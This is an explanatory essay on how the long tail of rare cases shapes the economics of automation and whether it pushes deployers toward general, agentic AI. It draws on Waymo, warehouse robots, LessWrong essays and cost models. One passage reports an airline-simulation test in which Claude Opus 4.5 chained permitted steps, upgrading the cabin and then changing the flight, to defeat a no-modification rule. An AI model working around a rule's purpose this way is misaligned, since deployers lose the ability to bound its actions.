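# Does the long tail of rare cases push deployers toward more general and agentic AI?

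## Rare cases, narrow systems and agents

A rare case, which engineers also call an edge case, is a situation that seldom occurs and that nobody specifically built or trained an AI system to handle. Each kind of rare case is infrequent, but together the many kinds, known as the long tail, can make up a substantial share of what the system has to deal with. Companies can keep their AI systems narrow and handle the exceptions some other way, or they can move to general systems that work out for themselves what to do. The choice is mostly about cost, but it also affects how much control people keep over the AI in use, which is why the subject comes up in discussions of AI safety.

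*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from Alphabet's self-driving taxi service Waymo, gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so software that checks only for free space would carry on, but a sensible driver would take another route or turn around.

Warehouses present a different kind of rare case. *STOW* (2023), a paper on computer vision for picking robots, describes crowded shelves that include items the robot has never encountered. Between camera images, workers may add products and robots may remove others, so the robot may not have a count of the objects in front of it. Amazon gave its Vulcan robot a sense of touch to help with such shelves, and reported at launch that Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the millions of products the company offers. When Vulcan cannot move an item, it can alert a worker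 to help.

In customer service, written rules can lack an exception needed for an ordinary request about an ordinary product. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop whose customer receives a broken chair and wants an identical replacement. The written policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. The shop would want to replace a defective item with an identical one, but the policy doesn't include that exception. An AI system that follows the policy therefore refuses the customer, which is the wrong outcome. Choi and colleagues call this a policy gap, meaning that the written policy and the organisation's real requirements differ on whether to permit an action.

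Some cases have no right answer. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 400 return scenarios around unclear wording in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused". They had four language models play the customer service agent, with seven possible outcomes ranging from a full refund to handing the case to a person. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. These are no longer the strongest models, but stronger ones might not resolve the ambiguity, because two people who judged ten of the tasks from the policy text also disagreed substantially. The researchers picked the cases for their ambiguity, so the result does not show how often real shops face such cases.

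### Narrow systems, general models and agents

The phrase "long tail" comes from statistics. *Taming the Tail*, a post from the venture capital firm a16z, gives an informal test for a long-tailed distribution: a data point picked at random will come from the tail at least half the time. Its example is internet search, where about 70% of search terms draw fewer than 100 searches a month each. That figure is a share of terms, not of searches. The difference matters to a deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an AI system to work and bears the consequences when it fails. A robot that cannot handle a quarter of the products in a catalogue may fail on far fewer than a quarter of its picks if those products sell slowly.

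A narrow system does one task within an operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and requests the deployer allows it to handle. (In driving, this is called the operational design domain.) A general model learns from broad data and can do many tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, are the best-known kind.

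A narrow system can have a general model inside it. Waymo's software only drives cars, but the company trained one component of it using Gemini, Google's general model, and then adapted that component to driving data. Waymo did this because Gemini's knowledge of the world helps with rare scenes such as the burning vehicle.

"Agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition, and the leading companies do not agree either. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the absence of a person. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition is more useful for the economics of rare cases, because a system that chooses its own steps might handle a situation nobody wrote steps for.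 Here, an agent is therefore a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools or moving things in the world.

### Generality, agency and authority

AI systems differ in at least three ways, which people often treat as a single scale from simple and narrow to general and autonomous. Generality is how many kinds of case a system can handle. Agency is how far it chooses its own steps. Authority is the set of actions it may take without a person's approval.

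Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) show in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that an AI system can be highly autonomous without being very general. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on several properties, including generality and autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction). A Waymo car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. These grades are their own judgements, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but the order is hard to dispute because the car does much more on its own and the chatbot can handle many more subjects. A system can also show agency within a very narrow setting. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) classes reorganising a section of a warehouse when stock levels change as basic goal-directed behaviour.

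Authority differs from both because the deployer grants it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat user involvement as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They describe five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised.

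Letting a system act on its recommendations also removes a chance for someone to review the decision first, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Instructions alone may not limit what the system can do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a language model instructed to act as a research analyst. With the right tools and credentials, it may still be able to put together a valid order to a stockbroker. The instruction steers the model's behaviour, but only a separate control that blocks the order can enforce the limit.

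Agency also complicates authority, because a list of permitted actions that is safe for a script may be too loose for an agent. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's documentation of a simulated airline test in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked under a rule that passengers could not modify basic economy bookings. The model noticed that passengers could change cabin class and that other classes allowed flight changes, so it could upgrade the booking first and then change the flight. The rules permitted each step, but the combination defeated their purpose. A script would never have found this route. Anthropic found that the behaviour went away when the policy's wording made clear that it was meant to block every path to a modification.

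Authority need not be all or nothing, either. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope": the system acts alone inside it, asks at the boundary, and outside it passes the case on or does nothing. In the version for uncertain situations, the system may take an action *a* only if

Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. The conditions cover the meaning of the request, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. Under such a scheme a shop's agent might send a small refund when it is fairly sure the customer qualifies, but need near-certainty before it closes an account.

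Five familiar kinds of system show how much a system's position can differ from one scale to another. The placements are rough, and a deployer can alter a system's position in the last column without changing the model.

| System | Generality | Agency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Low: sorts mail | Very low: one decision per message | Small: moves mail to a junk folder without asking |
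| Question-answering chatbot | High: most subjects | Low: replies when someone asks | Very small: produces text and changes nothing else |
| Geofenced robotaxi (one that stays inside a mapped area) | Low to medium: the whole of driving, in one area | High within driving: picks its route and manoeuvres | Large: moves a vehicle among people without prior approval |
| Scripted refund bot | Low: the requests in its script | Very low: follows fixed branches | Medium: pays out money up to a limit |
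| Agent with access to customer accounts | High: most requests a customer can put into words | High: plans and carries out several steps | Potentially large: whatever changes to accounts the deployer allows |

The refund bot can spend the company's money and has almost no agency. The chatbot can discuss nearly anything and cannot spend a penny.

### What a deployer can do about a rare case

When a rare case turns up, the deployer has five options.

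- Patch it. The developers add data, rules or code for that kind of case, and do the same again for the next kind.
- Exclude it from the operating domain. The taxi does not run in snow, or the bot does not take questions about warranties.
- Hand it to a person, an arrangement known as human fallback. With vehicles and robots this often takes the form of remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere gives advice or, in some systems, takes control. Where people do a regular part of the task alongside the AI, the arrangement is partial automation.
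- Use a more general model, in the hope that broad training already covers the case or something close to it.
- Give the system more freedom to act, either by letting it choose more of its own steps (agency) or by letting it take more actions without asking (authority).

A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025 led Waymo to use several of these in quick succession. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and that a backlog of requests slowed responses and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of the street with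 their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service in the area, which is exclusion. Afterwards it began a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, which is a patch. Waymo said it aimed to let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively", so the patch also gave them more freedom to proceed.

Deployers also mix the options in calmer conditions. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports on Nomagic, whose robots pick and pack warehouse orders. The company used a new model, which turns images and written instructions into movements, for the most common situations in which its robots got stuck. The company says this roughly halved the rate at which robots needed human help. It kept its older software around the new model to catch errors and enforce safety, and people still help with the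 remaining cases.

### The argument in steps

The case for thinking that rare cases push deployers toward general and agentic AI joins several claims that different people make separately. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Much of the value of automating a job depends on the rare cases.
2. Patching cannot cover the rare cases at an affordable cost.
3. Excluding them from the operating domain, or handing them to people, also costs too much.
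4. A general model covers them more cheaply than a growing collection of narrow fixes.
5. Covering them also takes agency, because nobody can write out the steps for a situation that nobody foresaw.
6. So competition erodes narrow deployment: companies that keep their systems narrow pay more or offer less, and lose business to companies that do not.

The essay *Value of the Long Tail*, from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the first premise with a self-driving car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Its author guesses that such a car would generate less than 10% of the value of one that needs no human help. A companion essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, supports the claim about patching by arguing that rare problems are numerous and differ in kind, so fixing one does not solve the others. Kahn cites Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, who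 holds that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs a person even once an hour. Waymo's use of Gemini for unusual road scenes illustrates the reasoning behind the fourth premise.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If a job is profitable without its rare cases, the deployer can leave them unhandled. If patches are cheap, or one person can supervise many machines, a narrow system stays competitive however long the tail is. A general model that recognises a burning vehicle and passes a warning to ordinary driving software makes the car's system more general but no more agentic.

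None of the premises is about how much authority a system has, but the cost of staff can lead deployers to increase it. A system that must ask before every unusual refund needs someone to answer. If that person's time costs more than the occasional wrong refund, the deployer has a reason to let the system decide alone. A deployer that can afford the staff to answer could run a general model as an agent and still give it little authority.

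## When the last few percent of cases hold most of the value

In *Value of the Long Tail* (February 2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that automating 90% or even 99% of a job often brings in only a small part of the money that full automation would, because a person still has to be there for the rest.

The essay's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver on one trip in a hundred. Someone who drives to work and back makes about 500 trips a year, so they would have to step in about five times. They can't know in advance which five, so they have to watch the road on all 500. Wentworth compares this with a car that needs no driver, which would free roughly an hour each weekday for every American worker, the average time spent commuting. A driver who still has to watch the road gets back almost none of that hour, which is why Wentworth puts the first car's value at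 under 10% of the driverless car's, and maybe under 1%.

Those percentages aren't based on any calculation. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on failures coming without warning. If the car could predict before a trip that it would fail, its owner could drive that one and sleep through the other 99. The owner would then get nearly all the value even though the failure rate was the same.

Wentworth ran into the problem at a mortgage start-up that wanted to automate loan approval. The company thought it could handle at least 90% of the conditions that borrowers have to meet, weighted by how often each one came up, and that proved about right. But most loans had at least one oddity, such as a government subsidy with extra paperwork, income from a side job or alimony, an unfinished roof repair, or a former spouse on the title. Each oddity was uncommon, but together they meant that staff still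 had to work on most applications. The company could not offer customers a meaningful instant answer, and the automation lost most of its value.

This is one person's recollection, with no figures for the hours or money saved. The company's goal of an instant answer also made the problem worse, since no answer is instant once a person has to look at the file. A lender that only wanted to cut staff hours might have got more out of the same software, but Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that too. The conditions depended on one another. A borrower might need document A, B or C, with B allowed only in some circumstances, so a person who came in to settle one point had to understand the whole application, which was most of the work.

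Many jobs have rare cases that need a person. Wentworth thinks the deciding factor is more often whether one person can usefully oversee many tasks at once. If so, the deployer can spread the cost of that person over many systems, and the argument is much weaker. Shared oversight fails when a person cannot react in time, as in the car, or needs too much context, as with the mortgages.

### How small failure rates add up over a job

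A little probability explains how a company can automate nearly every step and still need staff on most jobs. If a job has *n* steps, and each has an independent chance *p* of needing a person, then the share of jobs that need a person at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a job has 20 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of needing a person, the chance that at least one step does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. So although the system completes 95% of the steps by itself, nearly two thirds of jobs still stop and wait for someone. To get that down to 5% of jobs, the deployer would have to cut the chance at each step to about 0.26%.

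How much time these failures take up depends on what the person has to do when a step fails. On average, only one step per job needs help (20 × 5% = 1). Suppose each step takes three minutes by hand, so a whole job takes an hour. The table compares a person who can do just the failed step with one who has to redo the whole job whenever any step fails.

| Steps the system completes alone | Jobs that need a person | Staff time per job if the person does only the failed steps | Staff time per job if the person redoes the whole job |
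|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 6 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 95% | 64% | 3 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 18% | 36 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2% | 4 seconds | 1 minute |

Automating the first 90% of steps saves only 7 minutes of an hour-long job if a failed step means the person has to redo the whole job. Automating the last 10% saves the other 53. If the person can do just the failed steps, the first 90% saves 54 minutes. The software is equally reliable in both cases, so a long tail of rare cases does not by itself put most of the value in the last few percent.

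The formula assumes that problems occur independently at each step, but in practice they often cluster. A borrower with three side jobs may complicate several steps of the same application. If all the difficult steps fell in the same few jobs, only 5% of jobs would need a person instead of 64%. A deployer can check this in its own records by counting the jobs that staff had to work on, which is more useful than measuring the share of steps automated. The table also assumes that the system flags the cases it can't handle. If it doesn't, someone has to check every job, and the savings shrink or disappear.

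Automating the first part of a job can also be worth less than automating the last because workers need practice. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models workers who get better at one task by doing related ones. In the model, automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that machines cannot do. Automating the rest adds more. A comment on *Value of the Long Tail* raises a similar safety worry, that operators who rarely have to take over may lack the practice to do it well.

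Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built a different model, summarized in an abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*O-Ring Automation*, 2026). In their model, a product's quality is the product of the quality of all its tasks, so one badly done task spoils the rest. Automating one task therefore changes how profitable it is to automate the others. As a result, a company may do best to automate several tasks at once, in sudden steps, even if the machines improve smoothly.

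The same model also gives a reason to value partial automation. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest and can do them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can put more care into strategy after automating routine document review. The person may then produce most of the job's value in the last 10%, and the firm still profits from automating the other 90%. With Wentworth's car, by contrast, the driver still has to watch the road and so can't spend the time on something else.

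### Value that arrives at a threshold

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argued that fixing problems as they come up can never capture most of the value. A commenter replied that a product often becomes worth buying only once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which varies by field.

The commenter gave several reasons why customers might demand very high reliability. Some failures are too dangerous, as with cars. Others are minor but affect many people. If cars broke down once every 10,000 miles, many owners would face this several times a year. People who build on a product also need to rely on it. The commenter would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save their work.

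The commenter illustrated the curve with made-up figures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a product might win 1% of its potential market, at 0.01% it might win 50%, and at 0.001% it might win 99%. On these numbers, almost all the value lies beyond 99.9% reliability, which fits Wentworth's claim that the last fraction matters most. But a company that reaches 0.001% has only 1% of the market left to gain, so it can ignore the many rare cases that remain. Crossing the threshold also brings in investment, which pays for further improvement.

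Wentworth agreed with this account and said the commenter had put it better. They had disagreed more earlier in the discussion, when the commenter pointed out that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix problems as they appear and make a great deal of money. Wentworth answered that such software does not need to be very reliable, and that if even one in a hundred bugs at Google or Microsoft killed someone, lawsuits would have put those companies out of business years ago. The threshold account fits both points, because it allows that testing and fixing may be enough in some fields and not in others.

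That weakens the general argument for moving to more capable AI. A company only has to handle enough rare cases to reach its own field's threshold. Whether it can do that with a narrow system depends on how low the threshold is and how much each patch costs.

Thresholds also occur inside companies. A software developer who commented on *Value of the Long Tail* described services that have to restart whenever key data changes unless they can cope fully with missing data at start-up, so making one 90% resilient gains nothing. Under the demanding standard in another comment, an automated process doesn't have to handle everything, but it should make far fewer mistakes than the human alternative, and no new kinds that a human would avoid.

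### Where partial automation pays from the start

Some kinds of automation, such as cruise control and automatic emergency braking, are useful long before they are reliable enough to work alone. A car with these features still needs a driver, so they are worth far less than a driverless car. But because the driver is there anyway, automatic braking is worth having even if it helps in only some emergencies.

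Drafting can pay even with a high failure rate. Suppose a letter takes *w* minutes to write by hand and a draft takes *c* minutes to check, and that staff have to throw away a share *f* of the drafts and start again. The average time per letter is then *c* + *fw*, so the system saves time whenever

*c* < (1 − *f*)*w*.

If writing a letter takes ten minutes, checking a draft takes two, and staff rewrite the 30% of drafts they reject, the average letter takes five minutes. The system halves the work despite failing nearly a third of the time, whereas Wentworth's car fails 1% of the time and saves its driver almost nothing. The letter system saves more because a letter can wait until someone has read it, and reading is quicker than writing. This assumes that staff notice the bad drafts. If checking a legal or medical document properly takes as long as writing it, the saving disappears.

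Sorting works in much the same way. Gans mentions that radiologists could spend more time on difficult diagnoses if software took over the routine work of sorting cases by urgency. A sensible ordering of documents or scans helps even when it is imperfect, as long as people still look at all of them. If staff stop looking at the cases ranked last, the system decides which cases get attention, and ranking an urgent case too low becomes a much more serious error.

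Keeping a person in the process also doesn't always cost much. Another LessWrong post, *full automation is a slippery metric*, describes an employee called Hilda who may stay in an otherwise automated workflow because she costs so little to keep. The post also suggests that a company might keep a human chief executive for legal reasons even if software could do nearly all of the work. Neither case is full automation by a strict definition, but the deployer already has most of the savings and has little reason to pay for a system that can do without the person.

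### A test for deployers

A deployer can work out which situation it is in by asking four questions about its rare cases.

**How fast must a person respond?** Wentworth's driver must already be paying attention to react in time to avert an accident. A customer who wants an unusual refund can often wait until the afternoon. The product's design can change how much time a person has. If a machine can stop safely and wait, someone can deal with the problem a few minutes later instead of instantly. A promise of instant service shortens the time available, as the mortgage company found.

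The cost of human help depends on how much context and skill each case requires. A person helping a picking robot choose between two objects may only need to glance at one image, while a person handling an unusual mortgage may need an hour with the file. The person may also need more skill than the staff whom the system replaced. Gans describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on automation that removes the easier parts of an occupation. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, the accounting clerk is left with exceptions, problem-solving and clients. Fewer people can do that job, and wages may rise. A deployer that budgets for human help at the old hourly rate could therefore underestimate the cost.

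If each system needs help twice an hour and each request takes three minutes, one person could serve at most ten systems, and fewer in practice because requests overlap. A deployer also needs to know whether the systems tend to need help at the same time. The San Francisco power cut led many Waymo cars to send confirmation requests at around the same time, and staffing based on an ordinary day would not cover that.

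One way to estimate when a field can stop having people check a system's work is to compare the cost of a check, *h*, with the cost of an uncaught mistake, *L*. If a check would catch the mistake, checking saves money only when the system's error rate is above *h*/*L*. A shop that pays $3 to check a refund and loses $40 on a wrong one should stop checking once the system gets fewer than 7.5% of refunds wrong. A lender that pays $60 for a review and loses $30,000 on a bad approval should keep checking until the error rate falls below 0.2%.

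The value of *L* depends partly on the law. Wentworth notes in the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that liability is supposed to turn a risk to other people into a cost for whoever can prevent it. A deployer that does not have to pay for the harm it causes will accept a higher error rate than the public would want.

An average loss can also hide a disaster. The same discussion describes how Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, accidentally connected part of its testing software to the real stock market in August 2012. Staff fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but by then the losses had ruined the company. If a system could do that much damage before anyone steps in, its deployer needs a hard limit on what the system can do, however rarely it makes mistakes.

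## What it costs to cover rare cases one at a time

A deployer that patches its rare cases goes through the same cycle for each kind. Take a delivery robot that stops in front of a garden hose because its software mistakes the hose for a kerb. Fixing this takes six steps:

1. Detect the failure, from a complaint or an automatic alert.
2. Find similar examples. One picture of one hose is not enough, so engineers search the fleet's recordings for more.
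3. Label the examples, or simulate extra ones. People mark the hose in each image, or developers generate artificial scenes with hoses in them.
4. Retrain the model on the enlarged data.
5. Test for side effects. A robot that now rolls over hoses may also roll over low kerbs.
6. Release the new version to the fleet.

In 2020, after talking to dozens of machine-learning teams, a16z described much of this cycle and called it the "edge case engine". One example was Tesla, which collected a huge set of odd stop signs to train its driver-assistance software. Several experts also urged teams to prioritize testing, because a single upgrade routinely affected dozens of applications and the bugs could be hard to understand.

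Some of these steps take more work as cases get rarer. If a hose lies in the robot's path once in 10,000 trips, the fleet needs about a million trips to record 100 examples. Simulation shortens the wait, but developers can only simulate problems they already know about. Testing also grows, since a new release should not undo old fixes. If developers run one test per existing patch each time they add a new one, 100 patches take about 5,000 test runs and 1,000 patches take about 500,000. This growth is a serious burden for tests on a real road, though it hardly matters for automatic tests on a computer.

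Other patches take very little work. Anthropic reworded the simulated airline's policy, which stopped Claude Opus 4.5 from working around the booking rule. But releasing a fix for self-driving cars can mean a formal safety recall, as it has several times for Waymo.

### How the shape of the tail affects the bill

The number of patches depends on how quickly frequency falls from the common kinds of case to the rare ones. Suppose a system can meet a million kinds of case, ranked from most to least common, and the kind at rank *k* turns up in proportion to 1/*k*. The *K* most common kinds then make up this share of all cases:

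*H*(*K*) / *H*(1,000,000), where *H*(*K*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* ≈ ln *K* + 0.577.

Since *H*(1,000,000) is about 14.4, covering half of all cases requires *H*(*K*) = 7.2, or about 750 kinds. If frequency falls as 1/*k*² instead, the same calculation with squared terms gives far fewer kinds.

| Share of cases covered | Kinds to cover if frequency falls as 1/*k* | Kinds to cover if frequency falls as 1/*k*² |
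|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 1 |
| 90% | 237,000 | 6 |
| 99% | 866,000 | 61 |
| 99.9% | 986,000 | 608 |

In the 1/*k* column, going from 90% to 99% coverage takes another 629,000 patches. In the 1/*k*² column, each extra nine takes ten times as many patches as the last, but a small team could still manage all 608.

A deployer should keep patching until the next patch costs more than it saves. Suppose a company handles 10 million cases a year, and each case the system can't handle costs $5 in staff time. A patch for one kind of case costs $2,000 and lasts a year, so it pays for itself if that kind turns up more than 400 times a year. With the 1/*k* tail, about 1,740 kinds are that common, and they make up 56% of cases. With the 1/*k*² tail, only 123 kinds are that common, but they make up 99.5% of cases.

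Patching saves both companies money. Even with the 1/*k* tail, $3.5 million of patches saves $28 million of staff time. But with that tail, further patches stop being worthwhile once 56% of cases are covered, and cutting the price to $1,000 per patch raises coverage only to 61%. So patching can't affordably cover the rare cases in the 1/*k* tail, though it can in the other. Both tails are invented, and a real deployer's could be flatter or steeper than either.

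The number of kinds of cases also depends on how developers divide up the problem. a16z gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet security company that wanted to detect automated visitors to websites. These visitors came in hundreds of subtypes, but the engineers found they could group them into six or seven categories and train one model for each. LinkedIn supposedly had 17,000 entries related to IBM until it began suggesting completions as users typed.

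Variation between customers has the opposite effect. A music streaming company needed a separate playlist model for each country, and companies that analyse factory floors often needed a separate model for each customer or assembly line. Such deployers may have to make essentially the same fix many times.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

Few deployers know what shape their tail has, but they can estimate how much of it they have yet to meet. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) poses the problem with an urn of coloured balls. After someone has drawn a sample, what is the chance that the next ball has a colour that hasn't come up yet? The classic answer, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, is to count the colours that came up exactly once, *f*₁, and divide by the number of draws, *n*:

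unseen share ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

To see why this works, suppose a colour has probability *p* on each draw. It comes up exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Summing over all colours and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is also the chance that a ball has a new colour after *n* − 1 earlier draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states this as an exact identity between averages. In a large sample, the difference between *n* − 1 and *n* draws hardly matters.

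Suppose a shop's staff sort 10,000 requests that its bot couldn't handle, and 800 kinds of request appear only once. About 8% of future unhandled requests will then be of a kind that isn't among those 10,000.

The estimate can also help a deployer tell which kind of tail it has. In the 1/*k* example, about 47% of new cases will still be of an unseen kind after 10,000 logged cases, and 15% after a million. With the 1/*k*² tail, the figures are 0.7% and 0.07%, so 10,000 cases would be enough to tell the two apart.

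This only works if future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Waymo could not have foreseen the power cut from a log of ordinary days in San Francisco. The estimate also gives a fatal case the same weight as a trivial one, and it depends on how finely staff sort the log. Few requests count as new if staff treat "damaged furniture" as one kind, but most do if "chair with a cracked left leg" is its own kind.

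The sorting problem affects *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which extends the method to AI systems. The paper estimates what share of the situations a system meets has fewer than some minimum number of examples in the data. With a minimum of five, the share is about 95%, both for wristband sensors that recognise what the wearer is doing and for hospital admissions. But the hospital data covered only 275 admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the diagnosis code, so few codes were likely to reach five. The wristband figure comes from a very fine division of posture and movement. A system may also still handle a situation correctly when the data contains few examples of it.

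Their breakdown of accuracy is more useful. If *B* is the share of cases with too few examples, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-covered cases + *B* × accuracy on the rest.

Suppose *B*, the share of cases that aren't well covered, is 20%, and the system is right 99% of the time on well-covered cases and 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91%. Patching enough cases to halve *B* would raise that to 95%. A model that handles unfamiliar cases better, getting 80% of them right instead of 60%, could also reach 95% without any new examples.

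### Too many ways to fail?

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argues that some systems can fail in too many ways for patching to work. Engineers fix the easy problems first, and the remaining ones come from interactions among several parts. If any six of a car's 100 subsystems can interact to cause a new problem, Wentworth counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. If 30% of the car's problems were like this, engineers could spend millions of hours on patches without noticeably reducing them.

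The trillion is an overcount because it counts each set of six subsystems once for every possible order and includes combinations that repeat a subsystem. There are about 1.2 billion different sets of six. Nobody could patch that many either, so the overcount doesn't undermine Wentworth's argument.

A commenter raised a more serious objection, that these failures are not likely just because they are numerous. In the commenter's view, when a car that is safe on 99% of trips fails, the cause is usually something like the software classifying a woman holding a bicycle as a woman riding one, rather than six subsystems going wrong together.

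The commenter is right that the count alone proves nothing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) explains that a self-driving car's overall chance of failure is the average of its failure rates in each type of scenario, weighted by how often each type occurs. If each of the 1.2 billion combinations caused a failure once in a million billion trips, together they would cause failures in about one trip in 840,000. If each did so once in 100 billion trips, they would cause failures in about one trip in 84, and no single patch would make a noticeable difference.

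Wentworth replied that engineers whose car can fail because of one misclassified object haven't really started on the long tail. Human drivers have backup rules, such as "don't hit things", that don't depend on identifying the thing correctly. Wentworth also guessed that people almost never build highly reliable software by fixing bugs until they stop appearing. Instead, developers test every part of the code, try to break it on purpose and sometimes formally prove it correct.

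This is a good argument against relying on patches alone, but it doesn't show that a deployer needs a more general model. A narrow system can have a backup rule against hitting things, which covers a huge number of rare cases at once.

A deployer can check its own failure log to see which view fits its system. Patching will help if the same kinds of failure keep coming back. If nearly every failure is the only one of its kind, the Good–Turing estimate will stay high and Wentworth's description will fit.

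A falling number of failures can be misleading if a few rare ones cause most of the damage. Wentworth imagines a fire insurer that finds a way to prevent each sort of fire after it happens. It eliminates 95% of fires, but the giant ones that would bankrupt it are still to come, and with fewer medium-sized fires, it has less warning of them. Commenters objected that an insurer's policies cap its losses. Wentworth agreed that in practice long tails mostly consist of many unrelated problems, each with limited consequences.

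### The rising price of accuracy

Patching also gets harder to justify if each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. In its 2020 essay, a16z reported that developers may eventually need ten times as much data for what feels like a twofold improvement. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023), also published by a16z, gives the example of a hypothetical cherry-picking robot that costs $20 million to get to 80% accuracy, $200 million to get to 90% and $1 billion to get to 95%. On these figures, the first 80 percentage points cost an average of $250,000 each, and the last five cost an average of $160 million each. Going from 80% to 90% costs $180 million, which would pay for 12 million hours of picking by hand at the $15 an hour the essay gives for American farm work.

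Casado and Wang also describe how a start-up can come to depend on human labour. It hires people to handle the cases its AI can't, intending to automate those cases later. Its early investors care more about growth than profit margins, so it keeps hiring, and within a few years the whole organisation is built around human labour and can't easily be changed.

Both essays record what investors believed at the time, but they are weak evidence about costs. a16z makes money by investing in AI companies. The 2020 essay relies on conversations with practitioners, and the 2023 essay promotes generative AI by contrasting it with the poor economics of older AI.

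Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, measured how accuracy rises with investment in one field, computer vision. They started with a model that had already learned to recognise 500 kinds of object, then fine-tuned it, which means training it further for a particular task. They did this in 80 set-ups that varied the number of categories to tell apart (2 to 500), the number of examples per category (13 to 1,300) and the size of the model (about 7,000 to 88 million parameters). This gave them 4,000 observations, to which they fitted the curve

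*H*(AI) = *e*^*k* × (α/*D*^*a* + β/*T*^*b* + σ/*M*^*c* + *G*).

*H*(AI) is the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. *D* is the amount of data, *T* the number of training steps and *M* the size of the model. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated. Because *D*, *T* and *M* are all in denominators, each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

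The researchers then needed to know how much work an imperfect model saves. They treat classification as narrowing down a list of possibilities, and measure the uncertainty that remains using entropy, which for *n* equally likely options is ln *n*. The share of labour saved is

*r* = (*H*(task) − *H*(AI)) / (*H*(task) − *H*(required)),

where *H*(task) is the uncertainty at the start and *H*(required) is what remains when a competent worker has finished. Say a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, which is an uncertainty of 6.2. A model that narrows the list to five leaves 1.6. If the zoologist never makes mistakes, so that *H*(required) is zero, the model has done 74% of the work.

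Li and colleagues justify this with psychology experiments, from the 1950s onward, in which people took longer to choose when the options were more uncertain. But reaction times are weak evidence of how long a professional's work takes. If the zoologist has to examine the whole animal anyway to choose between the last five species, the model saves much less than 74%. Wentworth's mortgage company had the same problem.

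The gains from scaling up depended heavily on the number of categories. The researchers compared a small set-up with a medium one that had four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size. The medium set-up raised the labour saved from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on a task with 500. On the 500-category task, increasing data, training and model size by 1% each would have saved 0.85% more labour in the small set-up, but only 0.16% more in the medium one.

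### What firms would automate

Li and colleagues applied their curve to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. To find out how accurately each task must be done, they surveyed 3,778 people in 2023 about workers' typical error rates. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on the respondents' own reports of which occupations and tasks they knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

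They assumed that a system costs about $3.5 million to build and maintain over five years, not counting data and computing, and that its owner retrains it six times a year. The $3.5 million figure comes from an IBM forecasting project that didn't involve computer vision.

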